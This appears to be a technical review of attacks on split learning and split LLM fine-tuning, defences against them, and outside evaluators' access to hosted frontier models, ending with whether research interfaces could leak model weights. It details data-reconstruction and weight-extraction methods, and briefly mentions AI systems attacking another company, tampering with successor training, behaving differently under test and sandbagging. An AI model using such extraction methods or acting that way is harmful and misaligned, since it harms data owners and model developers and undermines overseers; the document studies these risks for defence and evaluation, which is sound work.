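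A less demanding defence relies on the attacker's loss being much lower than an honest client's, because EMGAN's generator makes images that the network classifies confidently. Li, Chen and colleagues had the server return gradients only when a client's loss exceeded a set multiple of the average. This brought EMGAN down from 81% to 38% for a client without images, and from almost 84% to 75% for a client with a few. Train-ME reaches about 75% with 50 images when it starts early, so the defence seems to have removed nearly everything the gradients contributed. It doesn't reduce what the client can learn from its own images. It also stops working when honest clients have little data, because their losses are then low as well.

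A server can also try to make a theft provable. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers the case of a company that supplies a proprietary network to cameras and other small devices, each of which holds the first layers and could pass them on. The server chooses a secret matrix and a secret string of bits. During training, it adds a term to the gradients it returns, and this term steers the client's layers until their activations, multiplied by the matrix, encode the string. The server keeps the term small relative to the ordinary training gradient so that a suspicious client doesn't notice it.

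Sigil lets the server put a watermark in the client's layers through the gradients it sends back, the same channel that a hijacking server uses. The watermark left accuracy almost unchanged and survived the removal attacks that Dai and colleagues tried on two datasets and four architectures. Sigil marks only the layers the client already holds, not the server's layers that the client wants to steal. But Train-ME and the other attacks build their copies on top of the client's layers, so a thief who kept those layers unchanged would also keep the watermark.

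## Split fine-tuning of large language models

A company that has trained a large language model usually wants to keep its weights private, and a customer who wants to adapt the model may have text that it can't share, such as medical notes or contracts. Split learning is a compromise between these needs. Most known attacks on it target the customer's text, and they often recover it almost word for word.

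A language model processes text as tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of similar groups of layers, called transformer blocks, processes these lists, and a final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In split fine-tuning, the client keeps the embedding layer, the first few blocks, the last few blocks and the final layer, and the server runs the blocks in between. This is the U-shaped version of split learning, so the client computes the loss itself and never sends its labels to the server.

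Customers want split fine-tuning because even methods that update only a few weights need enough memory to load the whole model, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) used LLaMA2-chat-7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion weights in 32 blocks. In their main tests, the client held the first six blocks and the last five.

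### What makes text different from images

A reconstructed image can be slightly wrong in every pixel, but a reconstructed token is either right or wrong, because the server chooses it from a finite vocabulary (32,000 entries for LLaMA2). If the server's estimate of an embedding is closer to the right token's embedding than to any other, it picks the right token despite any error in the estimate.

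The labels also repeat the input, because each one is the next token of the client's text. The client keeps the labels on its own machine, but it has to send the server a gradient that depends on them. The activations and the gradient therefore each carry information about nearly the whole sentence.

The server's biggest advantage is the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The client's layers started from weights that the server owns or that anyone can download, so the server has a good substitute for them before the attack begins. In contrast, a server using UnSplit has to guess the client's weights along with its inputs, and one using SDAR or FORA has to train a substitute for the client.

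### BiSR: a draft, then two corrections

Chen and colleagues used this advantage in an attack called BiSR, short for Bidirectional Semi-white-box Reconstruction. "Semi-white-box" means the server knows the architecture and base weights of the client's layers but not their current weights. The server follows the protocol throughout.

1. The server runs text of its own through the base version of the client's first blocks and trains a small network, the inverter, to turn the activations back into tokens. It applies the inverter to the client's activations and gets a first draft.
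2. The client sends the gradient for the output of the middle blocks. The server runs that output through the base version of the last blocks, uses the draft as its guess at the labels, and computes the gradient that would result. It adjusts the guess until the two gradients match as closely as possible.
3. The server converts the improved draft to embeddings and runs them through the base version of the first blocks. It adjusts the embeddings until the activations point in the same direction as the client's, then replaces each one with the nearest token.

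The second step resembles ExPLoit, the label attack by Kariyappa and Qureshi, but it is easier because a BiSR server already has a close approximation of the hidden layers, which ExPLoit has to learn together with the labels. The server also gets the words in order because split learning gives it the activation for each position. Gradient attacks on federated learning often recover the right words in the wrong order.

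Chen and colleagues trained the inverter on news articles in which GPT-4 had replaced names, dates and amounts with similar ones. They then attacked clients that were fine-tuning LLaMA2 on five kinds of text. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which depend on the longest sequence of words that the original and the reconstruction share in the same order, with 100 for a perfect copy. The first column gives results for an older attack that trains its own copy of the client's layers without the base weights.

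| Client's text | Without base weights | First draft | After gradient matching | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (names, dates and amounts only) | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Programming tasks | 60.3 | 65.1 | 83.0 | 92.6 |
| Maths problems | 42.3 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| Everyday practical questions | 32.6 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia | 47.2 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

The scores in the news row are inflated because the inverter had trained on altered articles from the same collection. The corrections helped most on programming tasks, which look least like news. With two other models, the finished reconstructions scored between 92.6 and 99.8 for GPT2-large and between 86.5 and 100 for ChatGLM3-6B.

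The inverter seems to work mostly token by token. A linear decoder scored 77 on the practical questions, not far behind the 84 of the network that the researchers chose. The server needs to train the inverter on text that contains names and dates, though they needn't be the client's. An inverter trained on articles with those details blanked out scored 74 on the news articles, while one trained on articles with the details replaced scored 96.

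Noise on the client's side hurt the model more than it hurt the attack. When the client added strong noise to its embeddings, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 32 to 139. The server's reconstructions after gradient matching still scored 72, down from 86 with the weakest noise. Distance correlation cut that score to 34, but only at a setting that also ruined the model. Larger batches weakened both corrections but did not affect the first draft. Most of the tests used batches of only two texts.

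### How close fine-tuned weights stay to the base model

BiSR depends on the "not-too-far" property, Chen and colleagues' term for the idea that fine-tuning changes what a language model does without much changing how its layers represent tokens. To test this, they let the client fine-tune its own layers on programming tasks for up to 24,000 steps before split training began. The changes to the client's weights grew by about two thirds, but BiSR's score didn't fall (93 before, 95 after). BiSR also scored 96.5 against Vicuna, a chat model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA2, when the server had only the LLaMA2 weights.

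The client's first blocks can't drift far from the base model because the server's middle blocks, which come from that model, must be able to use the client's activations. PCAT relies on the same constraint when it trains a substitute client against the server's layers.

Fine-tuning may disrupt inversion more for image models than for language models. Chen and colleagues trained a similar inverter for ViT-large, an image model, and its reconstructions got much worse as the client fine-tuned the model. An inverter for a language model of similar size was hardly affected after two passes through the data. They call this conclusion preliminary, and it rests on one model of each kind.

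### Recovering prompts and responses after training

A client's text is still exposed if the client keeps using the split model after fine-tuning, even though nobody sends gradients any more. The model generates a response one token at a time and takes each new token as its next input, so the activations for the response pass through the server just as those for the prompt do. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, used this to recover both prompts and responses.

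Their attack, PIDI, drafts the response and the prompt differently. For the response, the server runs the output of its middle blocks through the base version of the last blocks and takes the most likely next tokens. This is a form of model completion that doesn't require training the missing layers. It fails on prompts because the model predicts its own words, not the user's. For the prompt, the server uses an inverter like BiSR's, trained on 50 examples.

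The server then corrects the whole text by matching activations, 50 tokens at a time, because searching for a long text all at once often fails. In these models, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the server can finish one stretch before it starts the next.

Gu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the client held the first four and last four blocks of each. The table shows BLEU scores for Llama3-8B. BLEU is higher when more runs of words match, and its maximum is 1. Each cell gives the prompt score, then the response score.

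| Data | Inverter alone | Base last blocks alone | PIDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 0.56; 0.14 | 0.00; 0.84 | 0.87; 0.89 |
| Medical questions | 0.89; 0.18 | 0.00; 0.52 | 0.93; 0.83 |
| General instructions | 0.60; 0.01 | 0.00; 0.78 | 0.95; 0.92 |

Across all models and datasets, PIDI's average score for prompt and response was between 0.80 and 0.99, compared with 0.32 to 0.85 for BiSR without its gradient step. But the 50 examples came from the client's own training set, which a real server wouldn't normally have. Keeping more blocks on the client helped only a little. With six blocks at each end of Llama3.2-3B instead of three, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

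An obvious defence is to deliberately train the client's blocks away from their base weights. In *DualGuard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the client does this to its first and last blocks before the server takes part. When Gu and colleagues attacked DualGuard with PIDI, it kept prompt scores at 0.30 or below, but responses still scored between 0.59 and 0.99. They think the server's middle blocks pull the client's last blocks back towards the base model during the later joint training.

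Their own defence, ADMI, penalises last blocks that make the same predictions as the base version. It also passes the client's activations through a noisy bottleneck before they leave the client, and a side channel within the client's part makes up for some of the lost information. PIDI's average score fell to 0.07 or less in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and to 0.27 in the ninth. ADMI made text generation 18% to 25% slower.

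### A pair of adapters that only the client holds

In the federated version of split fine-tuning, the server averages the clients' layers after each round and ends up with the complete model, so it no longer needs the not-too-far property. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that noise can't protect the clients' data here, because the server can run a client's activations through the rest of the model and read the predicted tokens. Noise strong enough to spoil those predictions also spoils the training, which is meant to improve them.

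Their method, PrivPair, gives each client two small networks called adapters. The first alters the activations before they go to the server, and the second repairs what comes back, so the client's last blocks receive roughly what they would have without the defence. The client trains both on public text before fine-tuning starts. It trains the first to make the server's predictions as wrong as possible, but only in ways the second can undo. The adapters never leave the client, which throws them away at the end, and the finished model works without them.

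Jin and colleagues compared PrivPair with three older defences on three datasets and four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The next table gives the range of BiSR's ROUGE-1 scores over all twelve combinations. ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order and has a maximum of 1. The last column gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B in sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types, which was 39% before fine-tuning.

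| Defence | Text recovered by BiSR | Accuracy on bank requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95–1.00 | 64% |
| Noise on embeddings | 0.81–1.00 | 51% |
| Noise on activations | 0.95–1.00 | 49% |
| Distance correlation | 0.14–1.00 | 45% |
| PrivPair | 0.00–0.27 | 62% |

Distance correlation gave its lowest leakage when the model had stopped learning. PrivPair added about 40% to the total training time, mostly for preparing the adapters. On a small device with 8 gigabytes of memory, the adapters took up 144 megabytes, compared with about 2.7 gigabytes for the client's blocks of the same 3-billion-weight model.

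### When a failed attack is weak evidence

An attack that recovers the text proves that the text leaks, but when an attack fails, either the defence works or the test was poor. Politis and Pappas (2026) reviewed their own research programme to tell these two explanations apart in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, and found several tests that were flawed in different ways.

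In one experiment, the client hid its real activations among decoys. Attacks that used only the activations stayed within the privacy limit the researchers had set. But the client also returned gradients, which were exactly zero for the decoys, so the server could pick out the real rows in every batch the researchers inspected. Attacks that also used the gradients exceeded the limit.

Another experiment compared each token's activations with the next token, so it measured how well an attacker could predict the next token, not whether it could recover the current one. Politis and Pappas reject that result as evidence of privacy.

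They also stress that an attack's failure is evidence that a defence works only if the attack has been shown to find a known leak and to find nothing in scrambled data. In a study of 19 defence settings, only four of the 24 required attacks passed this check. Those four found leaks in 13 settings, and the other six settings failed because they harmed the model or because the server's part contributed too little. The remaining 20 attacks were too unreliable to show that any setting was safe, but this did not weaken the evidence of leaks in the 13.

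Estimates of mutual information need similar care. A common method gives a lower bound on how much the activations reveal, so a result near zero doesn't rule out a large leak. In an extreme example from Politis and Pappas, the client sends its text unprotected and a poorly chosen estimator still returns zero.

The study covers only its researchers' own experiments, so it can't show how often others make these mistakes, and its two largest experiments had three or four training runs per setting. It also doesn't evaluate PrivPair or ADMI. But its standards suggest that the failures in Jin and colleagues' table are more reliable than the one success.

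Jin and colleagues tested PrivPair against an attack that wasn't adapted to it. They trained BiSR's inverter on unaltered activations and didn't retrain it, since the server never sees the first adapter and can't produce matching pairs of text and altered activations. Many of the resulting scores are exactly zero. A list of common English words would often score higher, so the attacks probably broke down completely. A server might do better by training its own adapter with the published method. It might also compare whole collections of activations, as FORA does, which requires no matching pairs. In the federated experiments, groups of eight clients shared a pair of adapters, so one dishonest client could give the server the first adapter.

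ADMI's mutual information penalty is an upper bound, so the objection to lower bounds doesn't apply to it. But the bound covers only the activations, and the client also returns gradients during fine-tuning. The tests covered only text generation, which involves no gradients, so they didn't include an attack that uses them. The client also appears to send unprotected activations during the first stage of training, before it adds the bottleneck.

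PIDI's average score of 0.27 in ADMI's weakest case, Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, also understates the leak, because PIDI was not the strongest attack on that defence. PIDI scored 0.05 on the prompts and 0.49 on the responses, but a simpler attack, which ran the server's output through the base version of the last blocks, scored 0.76 on the responses.

### The model owner's weights

In all these attacks, the server tries to recover the client's text. The attacker has either the base model or, in the federated version, the current one, and in many cases it owns the model. None of the attacks is designed to recover the secret weights of a large model. To do so, the client in Chen and colleagues' main setup would have to work out 21 blocks of LLaMA2, with about 4 billion weights, whereas the copying attacks by Li and colleagues already weakened when the server held eight layers of a small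 image network.

*PISA*, a framework for split fine-tuning, aims to protect both the owner's weights and the client's data. Its designers argue that earlier methods protect one at the expense of the other, and that schemes meant to protect the model expose the client's data when gradients flow through the whole network.

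## What outside researchers can see and change in hosted frontier models

What outside researchers can send to a hosted model, and what they get back, varies a great deal, as three arrangements show.

- Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers train open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on its computers.
- The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US research service, runs researchers' code inside open-weight models through a software library called nnsight.
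- Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let a few evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, work inside the company on models whose weights are secret.

The table applies the five questions about attacks to each arrangement, with the outsider as the possible attacker.

| Question | Tinker | nnsight and NDIF | Evaluators inside a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might attack? | A customer | A researcher with an account | An approved evaluator, or someone who steals an evaluator's login |
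| What is hidden? | Other customers' data and trained models | Other researchers' experiments | Weights, training methods, unreleased models |
| What does the outsider already hold? | The original model's weights | The model's weights | Public information and access to released models |
| What may the outsider send? | Training examples, labels, loss functions | Any input, and code that reads or changes activations | Prompts and tests within an agreed scope |
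| What comes back? | Text, token probabilities, the trained additions to the model | Any activations, gradients or outputs the researcher asks for | Text, records and documents, and in one case information from inside the model |

### Training a model through Tinker

Thinking Machines opened Tinker in October 2025 with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The customer writes a training program on an ordinary computer, and the program calls functions that run on the company's hardware. The documentation describes four main functions.

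1. `forward_backward` takes training examples and a loss function. The server computes the gradients and keeps them. The customer gets back the loss and the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gave each target token.
2. `optim_step` uses the stored gradients to update the weights.
3. `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
4. `save_state` stores the customer's progress so that training can resume later.

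The updates do not change the original model's weights. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a correction to large tables of weights in the model. Each correction is the product of two narrow tables, and training changes only those. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, while two narrow tables of width 32 have 262,144 in total. The customer can download the narrow tables, which together are called an adapter.

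Customers can also write their own loss functions. The server sends the log-probabilities, the customer's computer calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to them, and the server uses that gradient to continue backpropagation. This is a U-shaped split in which the client keeps the loss calculation but no layers.

A `forward_backward` call therefore computes gradients but leaves them on the server. A customer can still infer some gradients by comparing the adapter before and after an update. In its first step, Tinker's optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by the learning rate × *g* ÷ (|*g*| + ε), where *g* is the weight's gradient and ε is a small constant. A customer who sets ε high enough can calculate *g* from the change. This reveals no secret about the original model, since anyone with its weights and enough hardware could compute the same gradients.

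### Running experiments inside a model with nnsight

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. Few university groups can run such a model, even though the download is free. NDIF keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share one copy.

1. The researcher writes code that names a point in the model, such as the output of layer 20, and describes what should happen there.
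2. nnsight packages these instructions and sends them to NDIF with the prompt.
3. NDIF runs the prompt through the model and carries out the instructions when the calculation reaches the chosen point.
4. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher marked for saving.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents the location of a landmark. They run a prompt about the Colosseum and save its activations at some layer. They then run a prompt asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and replace the activations for the landmark's name with the saved ones. If the model now answers Rome instead of Paris, the activations at that layer probably carry the information. The change lasts for one run and doesn't affect the shared weights or other researchers' work.

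The researcher can also backpropagate from any output and save the gradient with respect to any activation. Unlike a split learning client, an nnsight user can in effect cut the model at any point and move the cut between runs.

### What closed models return

Developers of closed frontier models keep the weights secret, and none is known to give the public access to activations or gradients. Customers get text, some control over how the model picks tokens and, for some models, log-probabilities. They can also fine-tune certain models by uploading examples, but they can only query the resulting private version, not download its weights.

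At the start of 2026, evaluators had little more access than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access (which includes activations, gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss function) on closed models. The paper drew on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements.

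An agreement from November 2026 goes further. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (working out what the numbers inside a model represent), will send researchers to OpenAI to "analyze model internals" with Goodfire's software. The access almost certainly includes activations, but it is unclear whether it includes gradients. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, though they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

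### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have no agreed vocabulary for access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Suitable for |
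|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Text from several versions, including ones saved during training and ones without safety training; raw chains of thought; the option to turn safety filters off | Outline of the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and how well they work | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests, settings for tools | Significant jumps in ability |
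| AL3 (white-box) | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

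Evaluators also need time. They get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week.

On this scale, nnsight gives researchers most of the model access in AL3. Tinker gives them roughly the access in AL2, plus the custom loss functions in AL3. Both can offer this much access because the weights are already public.

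The levels are less clear about activations, which matter most for the comparison with split learning. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box but leave it out of the AL2 package. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the same levels in a May 2026 report but put selected activations in AL2 and moved raw chains of thought from AL1 to AL2. A developer that promises "AL2 access" could therefore mean either version.

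Charnock and colleagues think every frontier developer could provide AL2 and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. They are more cautious about AL3, because activations and gradients could help an evaluator reverse-engineer the model. Among other evidence, they cite Milli and colleagues' method for networks with one hidden layer. They say developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators access through an interface.

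### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team of six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. It is unclear from the term "employee-like" whether they can read activations or gradients.

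Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published three weeks later. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

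OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower.

| Assessor | Task | Access described publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through its own software |
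| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Text from checkpoints; records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased; raw chains of thought, transcripts |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one stage of training. METR's agreement covers sampling, so METR can query the checkpoints.

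Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give OpenAI considerable control. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce doesn't accept payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

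In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access." Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

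Employee-like access differs from a research interface. An evaluator inside a company may read documents, source code and monitoring records that no split learning client receives. But apart from Goodfire's work, the published descriptions of such access cover testing models and reading records, with no promise of activations or gradients. Any secrets leaked through this access would more likely be about how the company trains its models than about the weights.

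### Why evaluators want deeper access

Until recently, external evaluators usually tested the finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The behaviour arose much earlier in development.

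- Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.
- Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

These reasons call for different kinds of access. Evaluators need early versions of the model to study internal use, and access to staff and documents to study procedures. Only the third reason is a strong argument for access to activations, because a model that behaves well after noticing a test may give answers that look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can use activations to train probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of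 a particular state. A probe might help reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Deeper access also makes ordinary tests more accurate. An evaluator who sees only text must ask a question many times to estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but needs far fewer samples with log-probabilities. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Tests that used the internals of open-weight models have found harmful behaviour that prompts alone missed, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors.

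Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. An evaluator with only a week to work may also not have time to use activations, even if the developer provides them.

### How RUSI rated the risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from RUSI's taskforce on secure access, is the main attempt to map what could go wrong. It draws on three workshops and on consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google, which has an interest in the outcome because it develops closed models, supported the project financially or otherwise. The report carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Google's.

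Hurel and colleagues rate each kind of access against several threats. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the attack significantly easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means they considered the combination not applicable. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one.

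| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Model internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Model internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
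| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The report also rates stolen logins and access that outlasts its purpose, both familiar problems in computer security, as high risks for computing infrastructure. It recommends logins that expire automatically, logs of evaluators' sessions, and secure environments from which nobody can export the weights.

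Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, but they don't say how many, and they note that it is hard to tell these from the threats researchers have demonstrated. Many of their examples come from outside third-party evaluation. The closest one is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which then ended up on a public file-sharing network. But a hosted interface is designed to avoid giving researchers the weights.

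The "high" rating for theft through reading model internals is easy to misread for the same reason. That row covers both activations and weights, and the main threat it lists is direct copying of the weights. An interface that returned activations but kept the weights on the server would prevent direct copying, but the table doesn't rate that kind of access separately. The table also has no row for gradients, which were the client's main source of information in the extraction attacks on split learning.

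## Whether these attacks show that researchers could copy a hosted model

The attacks on split learning don't show that researchers could recover the weights of a frontier model. The extraction attacks copied the last few layers of small image networks, and the client already held every earlier layer. A researcher studying a hosted model holds none of its layers, but would have some advantages that the client lacked. Making a functional copy is a separate question, because an attacker can do that without a research interface.

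Outsiders have recovered part of a production model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to a change of coordinates that leaves the outputs the same. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that made this possible. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major provider that still returned log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

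A research interface would return much more than that. Suppose a developer keeps one version of its model fixed and lets approved researchers send it text, see its answers, read its activations at any layer and request gradients with respect to those activations. Some interfaces might also let researchers replace activations, as nnsight does for open-weight models. That extra access would help an attacker a great deal.

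### The conditions, one by one

The table compares this researcher with the client that Li and colleagues tested in 2023.

| Condition | Split learning client | Researcher with a research interface | Hosted case for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A participant whose queries the server must answer | An approved user whom the developer can monitor | Harder |
| Hidden part | 2 to 8 of 11 layers | Every layer | Much harder |
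| Adjoining layers | Holds them | Holds none, but sees their activations | Harder |
| Architecture | Known | Mostly secret | Slightly harder |
| Matching data | Little or none | Plentiful | Easier |
| Weights | Frozen in some tests, changing in others | Frozen | Easier |
| Queries | Up to 100,000 in the frozen tests | As many as the developer allows, for a far larger model | Harder |
| Outputs | Withheld | Visible | Easier |

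A split learning server can hardly refuse gradient queries, but a developer can check who its researchers are, log their requests, limit what they receive and cut them off. No experiment has measured how much these controls help. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers have often defeated systems designed to detect malicious queries.

The biggest difference between the split models in these attacks and a hosted model is the number of hidden layers. With frozen weights, three attacks that used no images from the training set reached 80% to 85% accuracy when the server held five layers, but only 12% to 35% when it held eight. Guessing would score 10%. In a hosted model every layer is hidden, and even the fairly small LLaMA2 has 32 blocks with several layers in each.

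The attack also relied heavily on the client's own layers. With 1,000 training images and five hidden layers, a client that built on its own layers reached 90.8%, while one that trained a whole network from scratch on the same images reached 49.6%. The researcher is closer to the second client. Activations partly make up for the missing layers by showing what those layers produced for each text, so the researcher can train copies of later layers without having the earlier ones. Some hosted models are also fine-tuned versions of public ones. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, mentions a method that recovers a model's fine-tuned final layers when the rest is public.

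The client in Li and colleagues' experiments knew the architecture of the server's layers, but developers of closed frontier models publish little about theirs. Li and colleagues also tested copies with more, fewer, wider or thinner layers than the original. Train-ME, which learns from labelled images, stayed at about 90% in every case. GM-ME, which trains the copy to return the same gradients as the server, fell from 66% to between 11% and 18%. Keeping the architecture secret therefore hinders GM-ME, the attack that depends most on gradients, but hardly affects Train-ME, which doesn't use them.

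A research interface that lets researchers read the activations of any layer would also reveal how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Outsiders can sometimes learn about a model's architecture without such an interface. *From Models to Services* describes an audit in which researchers used response times to work out the general type of architecture behind one of OpenAI's models.

The GM-ME attack copied small hidden parts of a CIFAR-10 network almost perfectly with images from CIFAR-100, but did worse with less similar images of handwritten digits or house numbers. Someone copying a language model can easily collect text much like its training data from the internet and generate more with the model itself. The specialised data that developers use in later stages of training is harder to get.

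Frozen weights help the attacker too. With two hidden layers, GM-ME reached 92% against frozen weights and 53% against a network still in training. With five hidden layers, it reached 80% and 12%. Hosted models usually stay fixed for long periods, and researchers want them fixed so that others can repeat their experiments.

When Li and colleagues cut the number of gradient queries from 100,000 to 10,000 or 1,000, the attacks without training images did much worse on large hidden parts, though most still worked when the server held fewer than four layers. A developer might allow more queries than that, but its hosted model would have far more weights to recover.

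The last condition, access to predictions, also favours the attacker, because the developer of a hosted model can't withhold its outputs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a client that could see predictions used CIFAR-100 images to copy the server's layers very accurately, even when the server held many layers. An attacker that started with only random noise could still copy five layers accurately after two million queries.

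### The argument that the interface leaks

Every activation and gradient is calculated from the weights, so each one that a researcher receives gives an equation that the weights must satisfy. A research interface can't withhold these numbers, because they are what researchers want. One gradient is enough to reveal the weights of a single linear layer, and Milli and colleagues' algorithm recovers a network with one hidden layer.

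On this view, the danger is greater than the 2023 experiments suggest. The client in those experiments never saw a prediction, and in half the tests the weights changed while it was trying to learn them, whereas the researcher has a frozen snapshot and can see its outputs. The researcher can also read activations at any layer, while a split learning client gets gradients at one cut that it didn't choose. The attacks also sometimes worked on larger networks. GM-ME copied the last five blocks of MobileNetV2, an image network with about 20 layers, to within two percentage points of the original's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

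The argument is strongest if researchers can replace activations. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why earlier methods for exact recovery don't work on production language models, including that these models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input very slightly and see how the output changes. A researcher who can replace activations can make changes as small as they like, at any layer.

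Replacing activations would also help an attacker with deep networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that trained networks contain units that stay on for practically every input an attacker tries, and that the number of queries needed to switch them off grows exponentially with depth. An attacker who could set the activations that feed into such a unit could switch it off directly.

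### The argument that it doesn't

The opposing argument starts from the experimental results. The attacks failed on eight layers of a small image network, and on fewer layers when the task was harder. On CIFAR-100, where the original network was 69% accurate, GM-ME's copy reached 58% with four hidden layers and 1.3% with five, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, Train-ME's copy was still about 10 percentage points less accurate than the original when the server held only two layers. The attackers in these experiments also held the adjoining layers, whereas the researcher holds none of the hosted model's layers.

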